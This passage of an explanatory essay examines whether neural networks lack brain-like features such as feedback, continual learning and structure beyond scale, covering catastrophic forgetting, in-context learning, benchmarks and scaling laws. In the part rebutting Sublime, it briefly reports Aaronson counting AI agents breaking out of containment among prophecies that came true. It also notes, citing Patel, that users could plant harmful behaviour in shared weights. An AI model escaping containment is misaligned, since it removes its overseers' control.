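These savings matter less for a computer. It can store one copy of the weights and apply them repeatedly, as looped transformers do, or store hundreds of different layers if it has enough memory.

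### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Critics make a similar argument about learning. If brains don't use backpropagation, they say, general intelligence may need something else. Backpropagation gives each hidden unit a share of the output's error in proportion to the weight between them, and a neuron would need some way to receive that share.

Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, thought it very unlikely that the brain learns by backpropagation. He objected in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that information would have to travel rapidly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals away from it. A second set of neurons could carry the errors instead, but the strengths of its connections would have to keep matching those of the forward connections as they changed.

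Later research made the problem look less serious. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights don't always have to match the forward ones. Networks learned to recognise handwritten digits even when errors travelled back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually adapted to them.

In 2020 Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that the brain could learn from the changes feedback makes to neurons' activity, without the feedback itself having to carry errors. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.5 after the first sweep, and feedback from higher areas, which have received a hint of the right answer, then pushes it to 0.6. The difference of 0.1 shows which way the neuron's activity should change. Each of its incoming connections can adjust in proportion to this difference and to its own input, both of which are available at the connection.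 These adjustments approximate the ones backpropagation would have made.

They argue that brains do something like this partly on the grounds that evolution would probably "favour getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" needed for efficient learning (quoted in Yuan, 2020, *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation, Offers Insights for Understanding Learning*). That is plausible, but nobody has observed a brain doing it. The substitutes have also struggled with harder tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

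Loops make it harder to explain how the brain could learn by backpropagation, because the algorithm then has to retrace every step of the computation in reverse order. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider this biologically implausible, even though they think the case for ordinary backpropagation in the brain has become stronger.

The 2020 proposal also weakens the argument from anatomy. If backward connections exist to guide learning, the cortex would have plenty of them even if recognition were entirely feedforward. This makes the drug experiment valuable, because it changed what monkeys could recognise within a fraction of a second, too soon for learning to explain it.

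### From brains to intelligence

There is good evidence that brains use feedback to recognise difficult pictures. To conclude that intelligence requires feedback, we would also have to assume that nothing else could serve the same purpose, and the experiments don't support that assumption. Deeper feedforward networks reproduced some of the same effects, and in the largest comparison with human behaviour, a network's size mattered more than whether it had feedback connections.

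The argument would also imply that intelligence requires sleep and signals sent as brief electrical pulses, since brains have both. GPT-6 Astra has neither, and it still learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Some features of the brain are probably essential to intelligence, but others solve problems that only animals have, such as slow neurons and a skull of limited size, so finding a feature in the brain doesn't show that intelligence needs it.

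Recognising an object in a fifth of a second is a poor test of the critics' claim that feedback connections are needed, because it takes so few steps. Feedback loops should matter most for long calculations and for memory, and a model can already form such a loop by reading back the text it writes. Part of the loop in people also runs through the outside world, whenever they move their eyes or make a note.

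Sometimes the need for feedback depends on where information enters the system. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give the example of an animal looking for red berries. Its goal is represented outside the visual cortex, so only a backward connection can bias the visual areas towards red. A language model that accepts pictures can receive the request for red berries and the photograph in the same input, and its layers can combine the two as information moves forward.

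## Can a network keep learning when its weights are fixed?

A language model can combine anything in its input, but the input normally doesn't change its weights. If a user spends an afternoon teaching a model how a company keeps its accounts, the next conversation still starts from the same weights. People, by contrast, learn from almost everything they do. Many critics therefore think that continual learning, or learning that continues while a system is in use, is the most important thing these networks lack.

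### Why developers freeze the weights

A layered network can be trained further after its initial training. But *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that simply continuing to train a network on new data usually works badly, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers tend to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

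Fixed weights are also easier to check and cheaper to run. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that safety tests before release mean less if the weights change every day, and that users could plant harmful behaviour in weights that everyone shares. Giving each user a separate copy would avoid the second problem but waste hardware, because a set of weights runs efficiently only when it processes thousands of texts at once. Patel estimates that a copy serving one person could be more than 100 times less efficient.

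Some products do update their models' weights. Patel reports in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the programming tool Cursor has an autocomplete model that learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But every request trains the same narrow skill of predicting which edits programmers will accept.

### How a second lesson erases the first

A single unit with three weights is enough to show one of the problems. The weights start at 0, and the unit has no bias or activation function. Its first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1, 0), and its second is to output −1 for (0, 1, 1). Gradient descent trains it on one task until the answer is right, then on the other:

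| Stage | Weights | Output for first task (should be 1) | Output for second task (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the second task | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| After the first task again | (0.875, 0.125, −0.75) | 1 | −0.625 |
| After the second task again | (0.875, −0.0625, −0.9375) | 0.8125 | −1 |

Learning the second task made the unit's answer to the first wrong because both tasks use the middle weight. The unit can get both right with the weights (1, 0, −1). Alternating between the tasks moves the weights toward those values, and each round cuts the remaining error on the first task to a quarter of what it was.

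Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in 1989 in a network that learned addition. They trained it on 17 sums that involved adding 1, until it got them all right, and then on 17 sums that involved adding 2. After one round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

They also had a network learn two lists of word pairs, one after the other. People given the same amount of practice on the second list could still recall half of the first, but the network could recall almost none of it. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. Adding hidden units didn't solve the problem, though the network learned both lists easily when the training mixed them.

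The usual remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, but this requires keeping the old examples or having a network generate substitutes. Another remedy, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example above, protecting the first two weights would let training change only the third, and the resulting weights, (0.5, 0.5, −1.5), get both answers right. But each new task leaves fewer weights free to change.

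### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which Dohare and colleagues call "loss of plasticity". They tested for it with a long series of easy tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Each task used a new pair of ImageNet categories, so the tasks didn't get harder on average.

For each task, a feedforward network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, as if its hidden layers had stopped helping. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reported a fall from 89% to 77%.

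Forgetting can't explain this, because the test pictures always came from the task the network had just practised. In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned 100 picture categories, five at a time, while still practising the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

In the second experiment, more and more units had become inactive. A ReLU unit can become inactive if its weights drift until its sum is negative for every example. The unit then always outputs 0, and backpropagation leaves its incoming weights unchanged, so it can't recover unless its inputs change.

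As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each training step. This method kept the network learning throughout the series of ImageNet tasks and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the second experiment.

"Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" concludes that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs "a random, non-gradient component". The paper's results show that this is too strong for the ImageNet tasks, where weight decay, which shrinks weights without resetting any, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Weight decay worked less well for a simulated walking robot, whose weights became too small for it to stick with a good way of walking. Combining weight decay with random resets worked better for the robot.

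Either way, the training method caused the problem, and a small change fixed it without adding loops or new kinds of layers. Nobody knows how well this carries over to large language models, because Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic test on them too expensive.

This evidence doesn't show that resetting units solves catastrophic forgetting either. Richard Sutton, who worked on the study, calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. But the ImageNet experiment never retested the network on old tasks, and in the second experiment the network kept training on the old categories.

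### A function that contains a learning method

A stronger form of the objection is that a network with fixed weights computes a fixed function, y = f(x), so earlier events can affect the answer y only if they are part of the input x. Suppose a mathematician defines ten new concepts, each building on the one before. After a few months of practice, the mathematician can think about the tenth directly. The network can't store any of the concepts in its weights, so it needs all ten definitions in its input and has to work up through them every time.

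The usual reply is that f can itself be a method of learning. Suppose x contains two worked examples, (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3, followed by a new case, (1, 1). If a linear unit whose weights start at 0 took one gradient step of size 1 on both examples, its weights would become (2, 3), and it would output 2 + 3 = 5 for the new case.

A simplified form of attention, without the exponentials, gets the same answer with no change to its weights. It multiplies the new case's numbers by the matching numbers in each example and adds the products, which gives 1 for both examples. It then uses these results to weight the examples' answers, so the output is 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. In general, if the examples are x₁, x₂ and so on, with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, then

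(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …) · x = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …

The left side is the trained unit's output for a new case x, and the right side is the output of attention. With different examples, the same attention in effect learns a different task. Researchers call this in-context learning.

A network with fixed weights can still learn, as long as the experience stays in its input. Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a language model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs but became useful once it had seen how he rewrote them. At the start of the next session, the suggestions were bad again.

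### Six months of work in one input

Patel rejects the argument that a longer input might solve the problem of the input getting lost. According to this argument, new employees often take six months to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of work in its input might never need to change its weights.

The main obstacle is memory. Attention requires the model to keep a record of every earlier token. In Llama 3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights, Patel puts this record at 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so the record for a video of 1,000 hours of work would take about 320 terabytes.

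Training stores far less information per token than the network keeps for its input. Llama has about 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.075 bits per training token. The record of the input is therefore about 35 million times as detailed. Patel argues that this detail is partly a disadvantage, because people generalise by compressing experience into a few lessons. Newer designs make the record much smaller, and he doesn't think memory will be the lasting obstacle.

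Long inputs can also make a model less accurate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle.

### Notes for the next session

A substitute that takes less compute is to have the model write notes and read them later. Some systems put all the notes into the next input. Others store them in a database and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the current question.

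Notes can leave out something important. Patel found that the programming assistant Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

Patel thinks the problem is more fundamental, and compares it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. Each student writes advice for the next, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that nobody will play well on the first try, however good the advice becomes.

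The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the model that reads the notes has the same skills as the one that wrote them. It is more like an experienced musician with amnesia, who for many jobs needs to know only which piece to play and how the conductor likes it. Patel's argument is much more convincing when the skill is missing from the weights altogether, since notes are a poor way to teach a skill that takes practice.

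In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel's essay problem has an easy solution. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach the model Patel's style, Patel can save a good set and put it into every new conversation.

### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is in use. For example, the model can read a long document in sections and take a gradient step after each section to predict that section's text better. The weights then hold a compressed version of the document, so memory use doesn't have to grow with every token.

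Patel points out, though, that training a model to reproduce everything it has read is a poor way to teach it a job, because nobody gets better at work by memorising a transcript of each day. He prefers on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model gives the right account code a probability of 90% when its input includes a week of a company's records, and 20% when it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions without the records move towards its predictions with them. The model keeps what it inferred from the records without having to store the records themselves.

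This depends on the model first learning the right lesson from its input, and repeated updates bring back the problem of forgetting. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described this forgetting on Patel's podcast, in the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Zhang Yaqi's report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, whether the updates use self-distillation or imitate examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

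Another guest, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, said models eventually stop improving if they keep training, which is why companies still start again with new ones. These practitioners' impressions don't come from controlled experiments, but they match what Dohare and colleagues found in much smaller networks.

In a more speculative idea, which Patel calls dreaming, the model would build a simulation of its job and practise there. EfficientZero does something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. Patel says it would probably beat a human beginner after two hours of real play each, because it plays dozens of imagined steps for every real one.

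### Fast parts and slow parts

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes networks whose parts learn at different speeds. One part might change after every few words, another after every few pages, and a third hardly at all. The fast part could then store a new fact immediately without disturbing what the slow part has learned. The paper reports that one such network, Hope, improves continual learning and reasoning over long texts.

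This doesn't eliminate forgetting. *Nested Learning* calls forgetting "a natural consequence of compression", because a network of limited size has to make room for new information. To last, information also has to reach the slow part eventually, and the design has to get the right information there.

### What current systems learn from experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much language models improve over a series of related problems. In one of its six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and mixed formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and using fewer raises its score. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

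A good score might only mean that a model was capable to begin with. To isolate learning, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.4 without experience and 0.5 with it, and the maximum is 0.8, its gain is 25%. These are some of the average gains, with 95% confidence intervals:

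| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| History, shortened as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Whole history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Ten retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
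| A growing playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping everything in the input works better than special memory systems. It did work better than the notes and the playbook, but with GPT-5.4, retrieving ten memories worked just as well.

The systems often kept mistaken early assumptions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They clearly learned in sales forecasting but hardly at all in a task about disease outbreaks, apparently because of misleading correlations. Experts had judged that the pattern in that task could be learned.

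A gain of 100% would require a perfect score from the first problem, before there was anything to learn from, so 25% is better than it sounds. The models also date from early 2026, and learning within a session has improved a great deal since. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen from below 1% to 81.2% since March, even when models carry forward only their own notes. But each of its games is short, and the benchmark of Asawa and colleagues has only tens of problems per task, so neither tests learning over anything like six months in a job. None of the systems Asawa and colleagues tested changed its weights.

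Later benchmarks are meant to cover more of what a job involves. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) arranges tasks in series of 100 and lets an agent (a model that acts through tools) save skills for later tasks. *AgentStream* (2026) mixes tasks from different benchmarks, so the agent also has to work out which experience is relevant. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles with 120 series of five assignments. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small machine-learning research project.

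### Does the gap block general intelligence?

Sutton thinks learning only in a separate training phase is a basic mistake. "All learning is continual," he says in the Sequoia Capital interview. He and Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so whatever a system learned in advance will be only approximately right and need constant correction. This is a good argument for continual learning, but it doesn't show that the corrections require changing the weights.

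In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they build up knowledge of the job and learn from their mistakes, and less because of raw intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

Nathan Lambert took the opposite view in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning on the job, without a separate solution. Ryan Greenblatt took a position between the two in a comment on Patel's essay. He thought reinforcement learning could work much as people's learning does, but that models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt. He saw these as differences of degree, and thought something else limited the models on most useful tasks.

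Patel has since changed his mind about how soon AI will overtake people. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on November 13, predicts that AI systems will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people can, which would speed up everything else.

He still seems to doubt that notes and long inputs are enough. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that models are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, but "it can't be my video editor". In 2025 he had used the same job as his example of what continual learning would make possible, and had given even odds of its arriving by 2032. He now expects automated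 research to produce models that are capable in the general way people are, and to do so much sooner.

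## Does scale make up for the missing structure?

Patel expects AI systems to invent what current models lack. For years, AI companies tried to fill every gap more simply, by training bigger networks on more text. This worked so well that some researchers came to think no other structure was needed, but others argued that no amount of scale would be enough.

### The price of a better prediction

Developers track a language model's training by its loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a long text, where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here is 10.

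In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as training uses more weights, text and computing. Such a pattern is called a scaling law, and a common form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computing. No model can get its loss below E, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict which word a writer would choose. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to real training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put E at 1.9 and α at 0.093 for small transformers.

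With these values, ten times the computing multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. A model that starts with a loss of 3.90 would improve like this:

| Computing | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.90 | 49 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 3.51 | 34 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 3.20 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 2.95 | 19 |

The model keeps improving without any new structure, but each step takes ten times as much computing as the one before and brings a smaller gain. Halving the part of the loss above its floor takes about 1,700 times as much computing. The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a drop in the loss doesn't show which abilities a model will gain.

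### A lower curve or a steeper one

A better design can help in two ways. It can shift the whole curve down, for example by reaching any given loss with half the compute. Scale can then make up for the missing structure, because the old design can always match the new one with twice the compute. Or the better design can have a larger α, which makes the curve steeper. Its advantage then grows with scale, and no fixed multiple of compute is enough for the old design to match it.

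Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design before 2017. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as transformers, but did worse on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gap changes with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to bring its loss within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. These ratios imply an α of about 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving its loss above the floor would take roughly 30,000 times the computing, compared with 1,700 times for the transformer.

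They also undid four changes made to transformers since 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position. The older transformer was less efficient, but its curve had almost the same slope. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the computing, and the savings overlapped. In small models, replacing the LSTM and adding the later improvements together cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

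The LSTM, which has loops, gained less from each increase in scale than the feedforward network did, so its disadvantage grew as computing was added. This is a problem both for critics who say that feedforward networks need loops and for defenders who say that scale makes up for structure.

The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained in these experiments had only 29 million weights. They extrapolate that at compute budgets typical of notable models in 2023, replacing LSTMs with early transformers would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, but a small error in the slope of either scaling curve would change that number a lot. They tested a plain LSTM with one layer, and there is much less research on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers.

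An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fitted curves to hundreds of published models and found instead that changes in slope had contributed very little. But newer designs and larger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data. The direct comparison is better evidence about LSTMs and transformers, even though its networks were small.

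### Where the recent gains came from

Language models are still getting better at predicting text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text, measured before any reinforcement learning. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pre-training still has room to improve.

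*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February. These losses were measured on OpenAI's own computer code, which is more predictable than ordinary text, so they aren't comparable with the losses in the table.

More computing power alone is unlikely to explain why the loss recently fell seven times as fast as before. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth caused the earlier fall, computing power would have to grow roughly 20,000-fold a year to cause the recent one. OpenAI probably found better methods or data, or trained a much larger model than before, but we can't tell which from the losses.

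Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is less than five times the outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, which are about 2 × 10^25. On the transformer curve shown earlier, five times the computing would cut the loss above the floor by only 14%.

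The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the starting point, though. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a company trained the same efficient transformer every year with a larger budget, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay the same. This is less of a problem for Kaplan's claim, because the models improved a great deal without much growth in computing.

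Much of the recent progress seems to have come from changes in training, without any known change to the layers. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' capabilities but hardly changed their loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

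In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist also noted that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's not until late 2025, each about twofold. If both companies got this boost when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's later speed-up needs no separate explanation. The timing fits, but neither company has published enough to confirm this explanation.

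### Arguments that no amount of scale will do

A trend can't prove that scale will eventually be enough, and several papers argue that it never will be. Each argument depends on an assumption that we can check separately.

*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), which a leading AI conference reprinted as an abstract in 2025, argues that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence. One premise is that a network's input and output layers are fixed, so changing them means training again from scratch. Sublime concludes that an AI could never connect, as AIs do in films, to systems it wasn't meant to use.

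A fixed set of outputs can still allow a wide range of actions, as a keyboard's fixed set of keys does. A model that can write text can type commands for any program that accepts them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) counted AI agents breaking out of containment among the "wild prophecies" that had come true. The claim about training from scratch was already wrong in 2022, when DeepMind's Flamingo added image inputs to a language model without changing the model's existing weights.

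Sublime also argues that backpropagation needs an error with a derivative, which many goals don't have. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. In its simplest form, it changes each weight in proportion to

reward × derivative of ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The derivative comes from the network, and the reward can be any number, such as 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one. Sublime's own example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, shows that a win or a loss is enough.

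The most mathematical part of Sublime's argument is about systems that train in rounds, each building on the one before. Sublime assumes that the gain per round shrinks towards zero and concludes that improvement must stop, but this doesn't follow. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, yet their total passes 10 after 12,367 rounds and eventually exceeds any number. Even if the total did have a limit, Sublime gives no reason to think that limit is below human ability.

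In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) says that general intelligence can't emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". Bui describes them as static function approximators that can't reorganise their own structure. But in-context learning lets a network with fixed weights take on new tasks, much as a computer's processor can switch from a spreadsheet to a game without changing its wiring. Bui's argument is stronger for learning that must last for months.

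Part of Bui's argument is about "genuine understanding" and draws on debates such as the one over John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. He assumed that the answers are good, and the debate is about whether anyone understands them. So even if Searle is right, the thought experiment can't show that a machine would lack an ability.

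*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a related claim, that scale produces only "broader narrow intelligence" because people still choose each system's structure and training settings. But a system doesn't have to design itself to be generally intelligent. People don't design their own brains, and they can still learn unfamiliar tasks.

Bakshi (2026), a lawyer in New Delhi, makes a more careful argument in *What General Intelligence Requires*. Bakshi accepts the scaling laws but lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. One is that words must connect to things in the world. Bakshi argues that the requirements belong to different levels of description and can't be reduced to one another, so no single technical advance, and no amount of scale alone, can satisfy them all.

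The argument's weak point is its inference from separate descriptions to separate causes. Money has no simple physical definition, because coins, notes and bank records all count, but a power cut at a bank can still stop payments. Similarly, one change in training could improve a model's reasoning, its handling of ambiguous rules and its dealings with other agents, even if each has to be described in different terms. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. To Bakshi's credit, the paper makes five predictions and states what result would refute each.

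*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the still broader argument that general intelligence is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that would produce it. But training doesn't require such a model, and neither did evolution. Networks began to prove theorems without anyone having written equations for how mathematicians think. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out general intelligence in every other computer program, so it gives no reason to prefer a different kind of network.

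### What large systems have done in mathematics

Large systems have improved most visibly in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they solved open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though similar solutions to some of them already existed.

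Then, on September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. According to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is roughly a century of continuous work for one agent.

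The result also shows that Bakshi's objection to benchmarks has limits. The answers to benchmark questions are known and may have leaked into the training data, and skill at such questions may not carry over to anything else. This problem had no known answer that could have leaked. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from someone else's promising idea, but they still had to turn it into a complete proof.

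Network size alone doesn't explain the success of systems like this, because they combine several components. Layered networks trained on text supply knowledge of mathematics and generate possible next steps. Reinforcement learning rewards lines of reasoning that lead to correct results. Writing out its reasoning lets a network work through many more successive steps than a single pass allows. Many agents can try different approaches at once, and a proof checker, which is an ordinary computer program, checks that every step follows from the ones before.

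The last two are especially powerful together. If one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 10,000 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one, and the checker would pick it out from the wrong ones. But if the chance were 1 in a million, 10,000 attempts would succeed only 1% of the time. Extra agents can therefore multiply an ability the network already has, but they can't replace it. Real agents can also share partial results, which this calculation ignores.

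OpenAI hasn't published a test that removes these ingredients one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. Its latest models probably also repeat some of their layers. The proof is strong evidence that a system built around layered networks can do original mathematics, but it provides little evidence of how much the system's size contributed.

A system can also be very good at proofs but lack other mathematical abilities. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this, but finds it remarkable that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because a program can check the answer, whereas no program can check in the same way whether a manager has handled a dispute well.

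Aaronson complains about people who promise to change their minds when AI does some impressive thing, then choose another once it does. That complaint doesn't apply to Ord's reservation, because asking good questions was always part of a mathematician's job.

### Doubters and forecasters

In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. But they answered before nearly all the results in mathematics described here, and they had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach.

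In September, the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) announced a research group to look for alternatives to the current approach. The company's chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer. Sakana points out that brains learn continuously and need far less data and energy than current models. One of its projects is a way to train networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation.

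Sakana AI accepts that scale may produce general intelligence, but says people would still want systems as efficient as the brain. It also warns that a new design may look worse at first. The difference between lower and steeper curves gives that warning some support, because a design with a steeper curve can perform worse than transformers in every small experiment and better only at a size that few laboratories can afford to test. The success of transformers therefore doesn't rule out a better design.

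Others think that existing models are capable enough and that people use them badly. The best evidence for this is how much results can improve without changing the weights. For example, better software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But those games are short and have clear rules, unlike much office work, and Patel doesn't think a system like GPT-6 can fully automate that work.

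Patel's forecast for 2030 depends on AI taking over AI research, so it is not a claim that scale is enough. Part of his evidence is that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Patel compares AI research to the kind of mathematics that models do best, because both reward persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields. If he is right, current networks could lead to general intelligence by helping to invent something better, even if they never become generally intelligent themselves.

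Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In the November episode of Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he put the chance of such a self-reinforcing burst of progress within three years at 10% to 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI systems can keep making rapid progress with a fixed amount of computing and little new data, but his doubt doesn't concern any missing part in the layers. He still expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam by next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

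The study of LSTMs also bears on this disagreement. If the best new methods help only at large scale, researchers with a fixed amount of computing power will find fewer of them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this would slow progress, but expects the effect to be small. Davidson reasons that AI companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at a similar scale, so growth in computing power inflates their estimates of progress very little. This is a guess about how the companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

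### What counts as the same architecture?

Many people who disagree about whether scaling is enough expect much the same future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two camps. One thinks current architectures will be enough with more data, tools, written reasoning and "incremental architectural improvements along the way". The other thinks scaling alone will fail, but some of its members expect better architectures or new training methods to close the gap. Someone who expects transformers to succeed once they have repeated layers and a good way to update their weights could belong to either camp, and could truthfully have answered the AAAI survey either way.

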